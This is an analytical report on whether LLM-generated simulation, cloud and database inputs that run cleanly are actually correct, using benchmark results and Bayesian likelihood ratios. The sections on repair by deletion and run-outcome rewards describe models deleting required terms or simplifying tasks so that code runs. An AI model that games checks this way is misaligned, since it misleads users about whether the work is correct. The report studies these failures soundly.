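In a final experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call the parser and the 10-step run as a tool while writing. Each wrote one script per prompt, and an expert judged five of the six correct. The sixth, Sonnet's niobium script, passed every automatic stage but multiplied by the lattice spacing once too often. This made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction, or about 36 times the intended volume.

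### Cloud configurations

Nekrasov and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 457 requests for Terraform scripts. A script counted as running if it passed `terraform init` and `terraform plan`. To count as correct, it also had to pass a policy script that checked for the resources and settings the user wanted. 170 scripts ran, and 124 of those (73 percent) also passed the policy script.

Nekrasov and colleagues also classified each error by the stage at which it appeared and by what the model did wrong. Of the 774 errors that stopped Terraform, 94.5 percent were schema errors, in which the script didn't fit the resource types, arguments and nested blocks that Terraform's AWS provider accepts. Another 1.5 percent were syntax errors, and the remaining 4 percent were runtime errors such as a missing file. In 326 cases GPT-4o used an argument that the resource doesn't have. The researchers searched the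 provider's change history and found that 17 of these arguments were deprecated and the other 309 had apparently never existed.

The errors in scripts that passed were of a different kind:

| What the model did wrong | Errors that stopped Terraform (774) | Intent errors in scripts that passed (42) |
|---|---|---|
| Used something invented, invalid or outdated | 65.0% | 23.8% |
| Left out something necessary | 26.5% | 28.6% |
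| Chose something that didn't fit the request or the rest of the script | 7.0% | 47.6% |
| Broke the rules of the language | 1.5% | 0% |

Terraform catches invented arguments because it has a list of the real ones, but it can't compare a real resource with the user's request.

This may also explain a result from Nekrasov and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o extracts from Terraform's documentation. The share of scripts that ran rose from 37 percent to 70 percent with plain text extracts, and to between 80 and 84 percent with versions that used a graph of resources and their arguments. But in every version, between 73 and 75 percent of the scripts that ran were correct.

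A constant share can hide some improvement, because requests that were previously too hard now enter the group that runs. Among requests for which GPT-4o produced a running script both with and without the text extracts, it matched the user's intent significantly more often with them. The same comparison for the basic graph version showed no significant difference. (The paper's abstract gives 75.3 percent as the technical success rate of the best version. According to the results, 83.2 percent of its scripts ran, and 75.3 percent of those were correct.)

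In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) deployed the generated files. Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks for CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform, each with a reference template that deploys successfully. Their repair loop, IaCGen, checks a template's format, then its schema, and then deploys it in an empty AWS account. At each stage, a model that fails gets up to two general hints and four full error messages.

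Six models from 2024 and 2025 produced templates that deployed for an average of 24.6 percent of the tasks at the first attempt and 74.8 percent within 15 attempts. With hints from a cloud engineer, every model exceeded 90 percent within 25 attempts. Deployment is a demanding test, since 42.7 percent of the templates with correct syntax failed it.

It is harder to tell how many of the deployed templates were right, because the figures in the paper's abstract and introduction count different things, according to its results section. The abstract gives 25.2 percent for matching the user's intent and 8.4 percent for security. In the introduction, over 40 percent of the templates satisfy "resource or attribute requirements" and over 70 percent meet security compliance.

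To test whether the templates matched the tasks' intent, a cloud engineer listed the required resources and attributes for 51 randomly chosen tasks, and Zhang and colleagues compared these lists with the last template each model had generated. Of the 306 templates, 58.8 percent had all the required resources, 40.5 percent had all the required attributes, and 25.2 percent (77 templates) had both.

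The 25.2 percent is a share of all the sampled tasks, including any whose last template did not deploy. If 74.8 percent of the templates deployed, including all those that matched, about 34 percent of the deployed templates were correct. That share would be lower if more templates deployed or if some of the matching ones did not.

Zhang and colleagues used a scanner called Checkov to check the security of the templates that had deployed. On average, the templates passed 75.3 percent of the policies, but only 8.4 percent of the templates passed all of them. Most of the difference comes from requiring a template to pass every policy. A template with a 75.3 percent chance of passing each of nine independent checks would pass all nine only 8 percent of the time. The 8.4 percent figure excludes templates to which no policy applied, and counting those as passes gives 20.2 percent.

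Neither security figure measures whether a template does what the user asked for. A user who asks for a storage bucket may not mention encryption or access logs. It would help to know how many of the human-written reference templates pass the same policies.

### Fluid flow, official statistics and databases

OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid simulator, reads a folder of configuration files. In *CFDLLMBench*, Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 110 basic cases, which are variations on OpenFOAM's tutorials, and 16 advanced cases that experts designed from scratch. The best agent, Foam-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 92 of the basic cases to run, and 37 of those were correct. It got 10 of the advanced cases to run, and 4 of those were correct. In each set, about 40 percent of the cases that ran were correct.

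A case counted as right if its solution was close enough to a reference solution at the end of the simulated time. The measure is the normalised mean squared error,

NMSE = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σyᵢ²,

where yᵢ is the reference value at point i and ŷᵢ is the generated one. The limit is 10 percent, which is looser than it sounds because the errors are squared. The square root of 0.1 is about 0.32, so a typical error can be almost a third of a typical value. For temperatures around 300 kelvin, an error of 30 degrees at every point gives an NMSE of only 1 percent.

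The benchmark also awards half a point for an NMSE between 10 and 30 percent. The average scores imply that about 20 of the basic cases fell in this range. Counting them as correct would raise the share of correct cases among those that ran from 40 to 62 percent.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research*, ran their agent FlamePilot on the same 16 advanced cases. All 16 ran, and 7 (44 percent) were correct. FlamePilot had six more clean runs than Foam-Agent but only three more correct cases. Judging by the scores, a limit of 30 percent would have given FlamePilot 8 correct cases and Foam-Agent 9, so which agent looks better depends on the limit.

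*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested data-analysis agents on figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, under four conditions that varied the metadata and retries available. In the first condition, 71 runs produced a result, and 46 of the results were wrong. A wrong filter, such as one that selects the wrong group of people, caused 39 of these errors. In the third condition, which allowed repairs based on diagnostics, all 90 runs produced a result, and 21 were wrong. Almost none of these errors came from wrong filters. The most common were tables of the wrong shape and values in the wrong unit.

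Current models make similar mistakes in database queries. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) asked models to translate questions into SQL, the standard query language for databases. Only 1.0 percent of GPT 6's queries and 2.6 percent of Claude 5's contained a syntax error, but 17.7 percent and 19.0 percent lacked a dimension they needed, such as a region or an age group. These percentages can't be added together because one query can contain several of these errors. The missing dimensions alone mean that at most 82 percent of GPT 6's queries were fully correct, although 99 percent were free of syntax errors.

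### When the reference is wrong

All these figures depend on which answer is treated as correct. Xiao and colleagues argue that comparing flow fields point by point is too strict, because a slightly different mesh or boundary position can give a plausible solution a large measured error. They examined FlamePilot's cases by hand, found the flows physically plausible, and judged some of its meshes better than the reference. Their argument is reasonable, but they were assessing their own system, and a physically plausible flow can still be wrong.

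Checking the references themselves gives firmer evidence. Nekrasov and colleagues reviewed the Terraform benchmark's policy scripts before scoring anything, and corrected 117 of the 458 because they contained errors or accepted only one way of meeting the request.

Some of the remaining checks may still be too strict. Nekrasov and colleagues describe two intent errors in detail, and both are debatable. One request was for an Elastic Beanstalk "WebServer" environment, and GPT-4o left out the setting `tier = "WebServer"`. But the AWS provider defaults to that value, so Terraform would have created what the user wanted. The other request was for a serverless cluster with three broker nodes (servers that pass on messages), and GPT-4o chose the ordinary cluster type. Amazon's serverless version doesn't let users set the number of brokers, so no script could have met the whole request.

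*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) estimates that 17.5 percent of 508 database questions have a suspected defect in the reference query. *DRL* (2026) describes a manual check of 50 queries that GPT-4o wrote and that ran but didn't match the reference. In ten of them, the mismatch was not the model's fault. One reference query rounded a number to two decimals, although the question hadn't asked for that. Another returned an extra column. A third question asked for "trading volume", which can mean an amount of money or a number of shares.

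So reference matching understates correctness, but probably not by enough to close the larger gaps. If one in five of the mismatches above were actually correct, the share counted as correct would rise from 73 to 78 percent for Terraform and from 40 to 52 percent for the basic OpenFOAM cases.

A comparison of results can also pass a wrong query. Suppose a query selects the years after 2020 when the user wanted 2020 included. If the test database has no entries for 2020, the query still returns the right rows.

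### The studies side by side

Another study shows how much depends on the definition of "correct". In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) had GPT Codex 5.3 write Docker Compose files, which describe how to start and connect an application's services. The model saw the code of three applications but not the developers' own Docker files. To test a voting application, the researchers submitted a vote and checked that it passed through a queue, a database and two services and appeared in the results. All three applications passed a test of this kind, one of them after its Rust version was changed.

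All three generated files passed the functional test, but they put every service on one shared network, so a break-in at the public website would give an attacker a route to the database. In both applications with a separate backend, the files also opened the backend to the host machine, which the developers had not intended. None of the files was correct if the request is taken to include separate networks.

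| Input and study | "Ran" means | "Correct" means | Ran | Correct | Correct among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMMPS, aluminium (Holbrook and colleagues) | 10 steps without an error, first attempt | Meets a checklist of settings | 76% | 73% | 95% |
| LAMMPS, nickel | Same | Same | 33% | 29% | 88% |
| LAMMPS, niobium impact | Same | Same | 14% | 1% | 9% |
| Terraform, GPT-4o alone (Nekrasov and colleagues) | Passes `init` and `plan`, first attempt | Also passes a policy script | 37% | 27% | 73% |
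| Terraform, best version with documentation | Same | Same | 83% | 63% | 75% |
| CloudFormation (Zhang and colleagues) | Deploys within 15 attempts | Has all listed resources and attributes (51 tasks) | 75% | 25% | At most about 34% |
| OpenFOAM, basic (Somasekharan and colleagues) | Executes successfully, after repairs | NMSE of at most 10% | 84% | 34% | 40% |
| OpenFOAM, advanced, Foam-Agent | Same | Same | 63% | 25% | 40% |
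| OpenFOAM, advanced, FlamePilot (Xiao and colleagues) | Same | Same | 100% | 44% | 44% |
| Eurostat analysis, third condition (*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*) | Produces a result, after repairs | Result is not a silent error | 100% | 77% | 77% |
| SQL, GPT 6 (*A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*) | No syntax error | Matches the expected query | 99% | At most 82% | At most 83% |
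| Docker Compose (Grynets and colleagues) | Builds and starts, one after a fix | Passes a functional test | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Docker Compose, same files | Same | Separates the services' networks | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The rows are not a ranking of fields, because the models, the number of attempts and the tests all differ.

Task difficulty explains the largest difference within a single study. In the LAMMPS experiment, the share of running inputs that were also correct fell from 95 percent on the aluminium task to 9 percent on the impact task, with the same models, simulator and type of check. The aluminium task is close to a standard example and has few settings to get wrong. The impact task needs regions, groups of atoms, boundaries, velocities and units that all fit together, and a 10-step run tests little of that. But harder tasks don't always widen the gap. The advanced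 OpenFOAM cases ran less often than the basic ones and were correct less often, but the share stayed at 40 percent, a figure based on only ten runs.

How often input that runs is correct also depends on what the receiving program checks, because a mistake it rejects can't become a silent failure. Terraform compares each argument with a schema and stopped nearly two thirds of GPT-4o's scripts. A database checks that a column exists but accepts almost any filter on it, which is why so many queries that run select the wrong rows. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, wrong filters were the largest group of semantic errors, at 129 of 288. OpenFOAM likewise can't detect that an obstacle is in the wrong place. In one of the advanced cases, the prompt stated the positions of two square obstacles, and Foam-Agent still built the wrong geometry.

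Much of the difference between the two AWS studies comes from how the researchers judged correctness. Zhang and colleagues required every listed resource and attribute. If they had checked only resources, 58.8 percent of the templates would have passed. Among the templates that deployed, the share passing this looser check could have been as high as 79 percent, close to the 73 percent for GPT-4o's Terraform scripts. Their tasks were also larger, with reference templates averaging 155 lines and 7 resources, compared with 42 lines and 4 resources in the benchmark that Nekrasov and colleagues used.

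Better models crash less, so wrong results can make up a larger share of the remaining failures. In *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write quantum-computing programs and compared each result with a conventional solver's. On one task, calculating the lowest energy of a hydrogen molecule, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 793 times, mostly because it mixed prose into its code. About 22 of those failures were programs that ran and gave a wrong number. GPT-5.2 failed 43 times, but in about 39 of those cases the program ran and returned the wrong energy.

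## How much should a clean run raise confidence?

In the LAMMPS experiment, 95 percent of the aluminium scripts that ran were correct, but only 9 percent of the niobium ones. These shares depend both on how often the models wrote correct scripts in the first place and on how well the run separated correct scripts from wrong ones, so they don't by themselves show that a clean run is much better evidence on the aluminium task than on the niobium task. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, separates these two factors.

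### Bayes' theorem with odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If 75 percent of a model's inputs are correct, the odds that a given input is correct are 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, so odds of 3 become 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75.

Writing "|" for "given that", Bayes' theorem gives

P(correct | runs) = P(correct) × P(runs | correct) / P(runs)

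P(wrong | runs) = P(wrong) × P(runs | wrong) / P(runs)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(runs) and leaves

odds after a clean run = odds before × P(runs | correct) / P(runs | wrong).

This form appears as the "Odds Ratio Rule" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003). Its terms have these meanings:

- The odds before the run reflect how often the model gets this kind of request right.
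- P(runs | correct) is the share of correct inputs that run cleanly. False alarms push it below 1.
- P(runs | wrong) is the share of wrong inputs that run cleanly, and so become silent failures.

The likelihood ratio, P(runs | correct) / P(runs | wrong), measures how strongly a clean run favours "correct" over "wrong". If correct inputs nearly always run, the ratio is about 1 / P(runs | wrong). A clean run then doubles the odds that an input is correct if half of wrong inputs run, and multiplies them by ten if one in ten does.

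A clean run raises confidence only if correct code runs cleanly more often than wrong code. It usually does, but a time limit can reverse this. Suppose 60 percent of correct simulations finish in time, but 80 percent of wrong ones do because they leave out part of the work. A clean run then multiplies the odds that a simulation is correct by 0.75, which lowers them.

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition in *CVeDRL* for code checked with model-written tests, which can themselves be wrong. Let p be the probability that a test passes correct code, and r the probability that it exercises the faulty part of wrong code. Wrong code then passes with probability 1 − pr, so a pass raises confidence only if p > 1 / (1 + r). If r is 0.5, p has to be above two thirds. For a crash-only check, r would be the probability that the run reaches the fault and the fault stops the program,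 which is often much smaller.

### Similar evidence, different starting odds

The counts from Holbrook and colleagues can be put into this formula if every script that failed to run counts as wrong. On the aluminium task, 58 of the 80 scripts were correct and 22 were wrong, and 3 of the wrong ones ran:

(58 / 22) × 1 / (3 / 22) = 2.64 × 7.33 ≈ 19.3, or 95 percent.

On the niobium task, 1 script was correct and 79 were wrong, and 10 of the wrong ones ran:

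(1 / 79) × 1 / (10 / 79) = 0.0127 × 7.9 = 0.1, or 9 percent.

The likelihood ratios are almost the same, so a clean run was about equally strong evidence on both tasks. The results differ because the odds that a script was correct before it was run were 2.64 to 1 on one task and 1 to 79 on the niobium task. For a clean run to make a niobium script 95 percent likely to be correct, the ratio would have to be about 1,500, which means at most one wrong script in 1,500 could run cleanly.

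Doctors face the same problem with rare diseases. According to *Likelihood ratios*, an article on clinical practice, about 2.5 percent of people over 40 in south India have primary open-angle glaucoma. A positive test with a likelihood ratio of 7.9 would raise a person's probability of having it from 2.5 percent to only about 17 percent. Judging a patient or a script by the strength of the test alone is called the base-rate fallacy.

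For nickel, the ratio is 19, because only 3 of 57 wrong scripts ran. But these counts are small, and the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 3 to 21 for aluminium, 7 to 55 for nickel and 5 to 14 for niobium. The intervals overlap, so the three tasks may well have had the same ratio. The real uncertainty is wider than these intervals, because each model wrote ten scripts per task and tended to repeat its mistakes.

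*Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* includes a rough scale for medical tests. A ratio between 1 and 2 gives a minimal increase in likelihood, 2 to 5 a small one, 5 to 10 a moderate one and above 10 a large one. By that scale, a clean run was moderate evidence on the aluminium and niobium tasks.

### When most wrong inputs run

The evidence was much weaker in MooseBench, where Song and colleagues compared the equations in each generated MOOSE file with the equations the prompt described. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote files for 220 prompts and repaired them using only feedback from running them. Of the 220 files, 183 (83.2 percent) ran, and 95 of those were faithful to the prompt while 88 were not. If the 37 files that failed also count as wrong, 88 of 125 wrong files ran, and the ratio is 125 / 88, or about 1.4. A clean run then raises the probability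 that a file is faithful from 43 to 52 percent.

The same calculation works for other results:

| Inputs | Correct before the run | Wrong inputs that ran | Likelihood ratio | Correct after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMMPS, aluminium | 73% | 3 of 22 | 7.3 | 95% |
| LAMMPS, nickel | 29% | 3 of 57 | 19 | 88% |
| LAMMPS, niobium impact | 1% | 10 of 79 | 7.9 | 9% |
| Terraform, GPT-4o alone | 27% | 46 of 333 | 7.2 | 73% |
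| MOOSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 after repair | 43% | 88 of 125 | 1.4 | 52% |
| MOOSE, GPT-4.1-mini after repair | 4% | 48 of 212 | 4.4 | 14% |
| OpenFOAM, advanced cases, FlamePilot | 44% | 9 of 9 | 1.0 | 44% |

All of FlamePilot's cases ran, so knowing that a particular case ran should not change confidence in it. In the two MOOSE rows, a clean run raises confidence more for GPT-4.1-mini than for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because most of GPT-4.1-mini's wrong files crashed. Confidence in a file that runs should still be lower for GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote so few faithful files that one that runs is probably wrong.

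A clean run's likelihood ratio can change with the model that wrote the code, because better models make different mistakes. In medicine, people usually treat a test's likelihood ratio as independent of how common the disease is. Only 1 of the older models' 49 wrong niobium scripts ran, compared with 9 of the newest models' 30. That lowers the ratio from 49 to 3.3, although the value of 49 depends on a single script. A clean run was weaker evidence for the newest models because they had learned to write LAMMPS commands that work, but not to set up the impact correctly.

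Repair can also lower the ratio. Song and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash extracts from MOOSE's documentation. Without repair, 36 of its 164 wrong files ran, which gives a ratio of 4.6. With one round of repair and a tool that filled in missing settings, 84 of 141 wrong files ran, which gives a ratio of 1.7.

### If some of the failed inputs were correct

Counting every failed input as wrong gives the largest possible ratio. The true ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is below 1.4 if some of the 37 MOOSE files that failed were faithful, and below 1 if 20 or more were.

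For LAMMPS, the experiment with the null potential gives an idea of how much this matters. With the forces between atoms switched off, 6 of the failed aluminium scripts and 17 of the failed nickel scripts ran and met every other criterion. Most of them probably did contain a mistake in the potential. But suppose they were all correct and had failed only because, for example, a file was missing from the test machine. The ratio for aluminium would then be

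(58 / 64) / (3 / 16) ≈ 4.8

instead of 7.3, and the ratio for nickel would be 7.7 instead of 19.

The share of running scripts that were correct would stay at 95 and 88 percent, because the starting odds would rise by the same factor as the ratio falls. But nearly a third of the failed scripts on each task would be correct (6 of 19 and 17 of 54), instead of none.

### What a failed run shows

The rule for a failed run has the same form:

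odds after a failed run = odds before × P(fails | correct) / P(fails | wrong).

A failed run can be strong evidence even where a clean run is weak. Suppose 2 percent of correct inputs fail and 30 percent of wrong ones do. A clean run then multiplies the odds that an input is correct by 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4, while a failed run multiplies them by 0.02 / 0.30, which divides them by 15. If an input has an even chance of being correct, a clean run raises that to 58 percent and a failed run lowers it to 6 percent. The clean run has a small effect because most wrong inputs also run without failing.

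This depends on false alarms being rare. If 20 percent of correct inputs fail, confidence that the code is correct is 53 percent after a clean run and 40 percent after a failure, so neither result is much use.

In *BACE*, Silva and Perera (2026) built this asymmetry into a system that generates code and tests together and updates its confidence in both. Each problem comes with one to three example inputs and outputs, which the system treats as valid tests. Silva and Perera assume that correct code always passes a valid test, so code that fails one of these examples receives an infinite penalty. Passing an example multiplies the odds that the code is correct by at most 1/β, where β is the probability that wrong code passes a valid test. An infinite penalty would be too harsh for ordinary simulator runs, because some failures are false alarms.

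### Running it again

Repeating a clean run on the same input should raise confidence very little. Most programs do the same thing each time, so a wrong input that ran once will nearly always run again, just as a correct one will. The second run therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Repeating a clean run helps only with intermittent faults. If a clean run of a MOOSE file has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, the first one raises the probability that the file is faithful from 43 to about 52 percent, and nine more leave it there. Treating the ten runs as independent would multiply the odds by 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, and wrongly raise the probability to 96 percent. Silva and Perera avoid this mistake by leaving out results that their system has already counted.

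Overlapping checks need similar care. Of the 79 wrong niobium scripts, 47 passed the parser, and 10 of those 47 ran. Passing the parser therefore contributes a factor of 79 / 47 ≈ 1.7, and running after that contributes another 47 / 10 = 4.7. Their product is the ratio of 7.9, so multiplying 7.9 by 1.7 would count the parser twice.

Running a program on new inputs adds evidence. If a program crashes on 1 percent of the inputs it receives in use, the chance that it runs cleanly on 300 of them chosen at random is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So 300 clean runs make a crash rate of 1 percent or more fairly implausible. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas for this situation that also account for the distribution of inputs and the tester's prior beliefs. But if the check detects only crashes, the 300 runs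 give evidence about the crash rate, not the rate of wrong results.

### Estimating the ratio from a sample

A team that uses generated inputs can estimate its own ratio by checking a random sample of the inputs that ran. If failed inputs count as wrong, the formula simplifies to

likelihood ratio = 1 + (inputs that failed) / (wrong inputs that ran).

For the aluminium scripts, this is 1 + 19 / 3 ≈ 7.3, as before.

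Suppose a model writes 400 inputs, of which 300 run and 100 fail. An expert picks 60 of the 300 at random, compares each with its request, and finds that 45 are correct. That is a share s of 45 / 60 = 75 percent. The Wilson interval, which Song and colleagues also use for some of their error rates, gives the uncertainty for a sample of n:

(s + z²/2n ± z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 60 and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it runs from 63 to 84 percent.

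About 75 of the 300 inputs that ran are therefore wrong, and the ratio is 1 + 100 / 75 ≈ 2.3. With the same formula, the ends of the interval give ratios of 1.9 and 3.1, so a clean run is only weak evidence of correctness here. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many checks.

The expert should also look at some of the failures. If 3 of 30 randomly chosen failures are false alarms, about 10 of the 100 failed inputs were correct. That makes about 235 correct inputs, of which 225 ran, and 165 wrong ones, of which 75 ran. The ratio for a clean run falls to 2.1, while a failed run divides the odds by about 13. This team could reject failed inputs and lose few correct ones, but it would still need another check for those that run.

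The team needs only the 75 percent to decide whether to trust more inputs of the same kind from the same model. The ratio becomes useful when the starting odds change, for instance because the requests become harder. Even then it is a rough guide, since harder requests may lead to different mistakes, and the team would need a new sample for a new model.

The sample should also cover only one kind of task. Across all three LAMMPS tasks, 82 of the 98 scripts that ran were correct (84 percent), but that figure is badly misleading for niobium scripts.

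## What happens when code is revised, or a model trained, until the run succeeds?

Many systems that generate code use a repair loop, which usually stops at the first clean run. Code that crashes therefore goes back to the model for revision, but code with only silent mistakes passes on its first run.

Suppose a model writes 100 simulation inputs. Half contain a mistake that crashes the simulator. Independently, 40 percent contain a mistake that produces no error, such as a wrong heat source.

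| | Ran | Correct | Silent failures | Correct among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| After repair, if every fix is sound | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After repair, if half the fixes add a silent mistake | 100 | 45 | 55 | 45% |

If the loop fixes every crash and changes nothing else, the share of files that run rises by 50 percentage points, but the share of all files that are correct rises by only 30. Silent failures double because the repaired files still contain their silent mistakes. The share of running files that are correct stays at 60 percent, or falls if some of the fixes do damage. It can also fall without any bad fixes if difficult requests lead to both more crashes and more silent mistakes, since most of the repaired files then come from difficult requests.

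Either way, a clean run loses its value as evidence, because its likelihood ratio falls from 3.5 to 1 once every file runs.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's results on MooseBench resemble the last row of the table. When Song and colleagues added a round of repair and the tool that fills in missing settings, 71 more of its 220 files ran, but only 23 more both ran and were faithful to the prompt. The share of running files that were faithful fell from 61 to 48 percent. Some of this change may be due to the tool rather than the repair.

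More rounds wouldn't help with the silent failures. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) points out that once a solver runs a program successfully, its feedback no longer shows any sign of a mismatch with the request, such as a missing constraint.

A change to a system can also affect executability and quality by very different amounts. *Sci-Mind* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mathematical modelling competitions that repairs its code until it runs successfully or the retries run out. Before the system writes any code, one model proposes a mathematical approach and another criticises it. Removing this debate barely changed executability, which fell from 96.4 to 94.0 percent, but lowered the score for modelling rigour from 8.92 to 7.45 out of 10. With the debate kept but the library of past solutions removed, executability fell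 to 55.2 percent and rigour only to 8.50. Automated evaluators gave the rigour scores, so these are rougher than the executability figures.

### How MooseBench checks the physics

MooseBench has 220 prompts from seven areas of physics. Almost half concern heat conduction, and the rest cover flow through porous materials, elasticity, plasticity and changes in a material's internal structure. Each prompt describes the geometry, material values and conditions in engineering language, without using MOOSE's own names. An expert wrote a reference input file for each prompt.

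Because each object in a MOOSE file has a known effect on the equations, a program can work them out without running the simulation. Take a request to simulate how the temperature T in a steel rod changes over time. The equation is

ρc ∂T/∂t − ∇·(k∇T) = 0,

where ρ is the density, c the heat capacity and k the conductivity. One MOOSE object supplies the time term and another the conduction term. If a model leaves out the first, the file encodes only

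−∇·(k∇T) = 0,

which describes the rod after its temperature has stopped changing. MOOSE solves this in one step and reports no error.

To reconstruct the equations, the program looks up each object in a table of terms, then adds the boundary conditions, starting values, coefficients and treatment of time. It does the same for the expert's file and compares the two at a list of checkpoints. The result is the Intent Fidelity Score:

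score = 1 − (weight of failed checkpoints) / (weight of all checkpoints)

Song and colleagues weighted each kind of error by how much it typically changes the physics. The weights are 4 for a missing time term, 3 for a wrong main term, 2 for a wrong type of boundary or starting condition, 1 for a wrong value and 0.7 for a missing source. They count a file as faithful if it scores at least 0.85.

Suppose the checkpoints for the steel rod are the time term, the conduction term, two boundary conditions and a starting condition. Their weights add up to 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 13, so a file without the time term scores 1 − 4/13 = 0.69 and fails. Leaving out a source lowers the score much less. If the only checkpoints for the heated rod from earlier were the conduction term, the source and two end conditions, the weights would add up to 3 + 0.7 + 2 + 2 = 7.7. A file without the source would then score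 1 − 0.7/7.7 = 0.91 and count as faithful, even though the simulated rod would stay cold.

The criterion for running is also lenient. A file passes if MOOSE exits with code 0, if it starts solving before the first error, or if no error appears within 2 seconds. A simulation that starts and then fails to converge therefore counts as having run. A full run would have caught some of the files that MooseBench records as running but wrong.

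### Run feedback and equation feedback

Song and colleagues compared two ways of revising the files. One used feedback from running them. In the other, the model first listed the equations, conditions and coefficients that the prompt called for, and wrote the file from that list. The program then reconstructed the equations in the file and reported any differences from the list, such as a missing time term. The expert's reference was used only in the final scoring, so this feedback couldn't correct a misreading of the prompt. Both methods used the same tool to fill in missing settings.

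| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran and faithful | Ran but encoded the wrong physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Run | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Run | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Run | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

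All percentages are shares of the 220 cases. Among the files that ran, about half were faithful with run feedback, compared with about two thirds with equation feedback.

More files also ran with equation feedback, even though that feedback contained nothing about execution. The difference was largest for GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model: 63.2 percent of its files ran with equation feedback, compared with 25.5 percent without it. Song and colleagues suggest that files written from a list of equations refer to variables and materials more consistently. MOOSE's log, by contrast, usually shows only the first problem.

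The comparison probably overstates how much the type of feedback matters, because only the equation method began with a list of what the prompt required. The paper is also inconsistent about the run feedback. According to its main text, the models received run logs, but the prompt in its appendix contains only a warning that the file may have errors and a request to review it. If that was all the models received, the experiment compared a detailed report with hardly any information. The finding that 39 to 40 percent of cases ran with the wrong physics doesn't depend on this comparison, but it does depend on the score and the criterion for running.

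The score doesn't assess the mesh (the grid on which MOOSE solves the equations), the solver's convergence or the error that comes from replacing continuous equations with a grid. It can also miss a wrong coefficient in a chain of material definitions. Of 766 imperfect files that models wrote without any repair, 12.5 percent had errors only in coefficients or materials, and these files scored 0.94 on average. In one example, a model set the conductivity to 0.3 instead of 3, so heat spread ten times too slowly.

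To look for these errors, Song and colleagues added a second score that compares material values directly. They could calculate it for 176 files, 32 of which had a high fidelity score but a low material score. So some of the files in the "faithful" column are probably wrong too.

### Repair by deletion

A model can remove an error message by deleting the part of the file that caused it. For example, if the time term refers to a material property that the file never defines, deleting the term stops the error just as defining the property would. The simulation then runs, but nothing in it changes over time.

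In one elasticity case, the first file contained the right stress terms but referred to an undefined material property. The model removed the stress terms, and the score fell from 0.61 to 0. In another, a nearly correct file had a small mismatch in a material property. The model restructured the whole file, lost two of the three boundary conditions and changed the treatment of time, and the score fell from 0.90 to 0.41.

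Song and colleagues also tested what happens when execution is the stated goal. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 20 prompts involving several coupled physical processes and told it to write a minimal runnable substitute if the full simulation was difficult. The number of files that ran rose from 4 to 16, but the average score barely changed, from 0.711 to 0.722. Four of the files that ran scored at least 0.1 lower than the model's ordinary attempt. For a prompt that asked for heat and carbon spreading through a two-dimensional steel part, the model wrote a one-dimensional simulation of heat alone. With equation feedback, 17 of the 20 files ran and the average score was 0.829, so most of the files could be made to run without this simplification.

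This test shows that executability can quadruple with almost no change in how well the files match their prompts. Because the instruction explicitly allowed substitutes, the result doesn't measure how often a model would simplify on its own.

### Run outcomes as a training reward

Unlike a repair loop, which changes one file, training on run outcomes changes the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs for many tasks, a harness gives each program a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward programs more likely. If the reward depends only on whether a program runs cleanly, training favours programs that do, whether or not they are correct.

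As early as 2022, *CodeRL* distinguished code that runs from code that passes its tests, giving different rewards for compile errors, runtime errors, failed tests and passing every test. Two later schemes also reward partial progress. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives credit for valid syntax, running without an error and printing any output. In *RLPF* (2026), Jing, Cui and colleagues trained a model to write fast programs and ranked failed programs by how far they got.

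| Outcome | *CodeRL* | *SecureCodeRL* | Jing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not parse or compile | −1.0 | 0 | 0 (−0.05 if there is no code) |
| Crashes | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Runs but fails every test | −0.3 | 0.4, or 0.6 if it prints anything | 0.10 |
| Passes every test | 1.0 | 1.0 | At least 0.15 |

In *SecureCodeRL*, a program that prints output but fails every test gets 0.4 more reward than one that crashes, and passing every test adds another 0.4. Jing and colleagues chose much smaller steps and ensured that a correct program always gets more reward than a wrong one.

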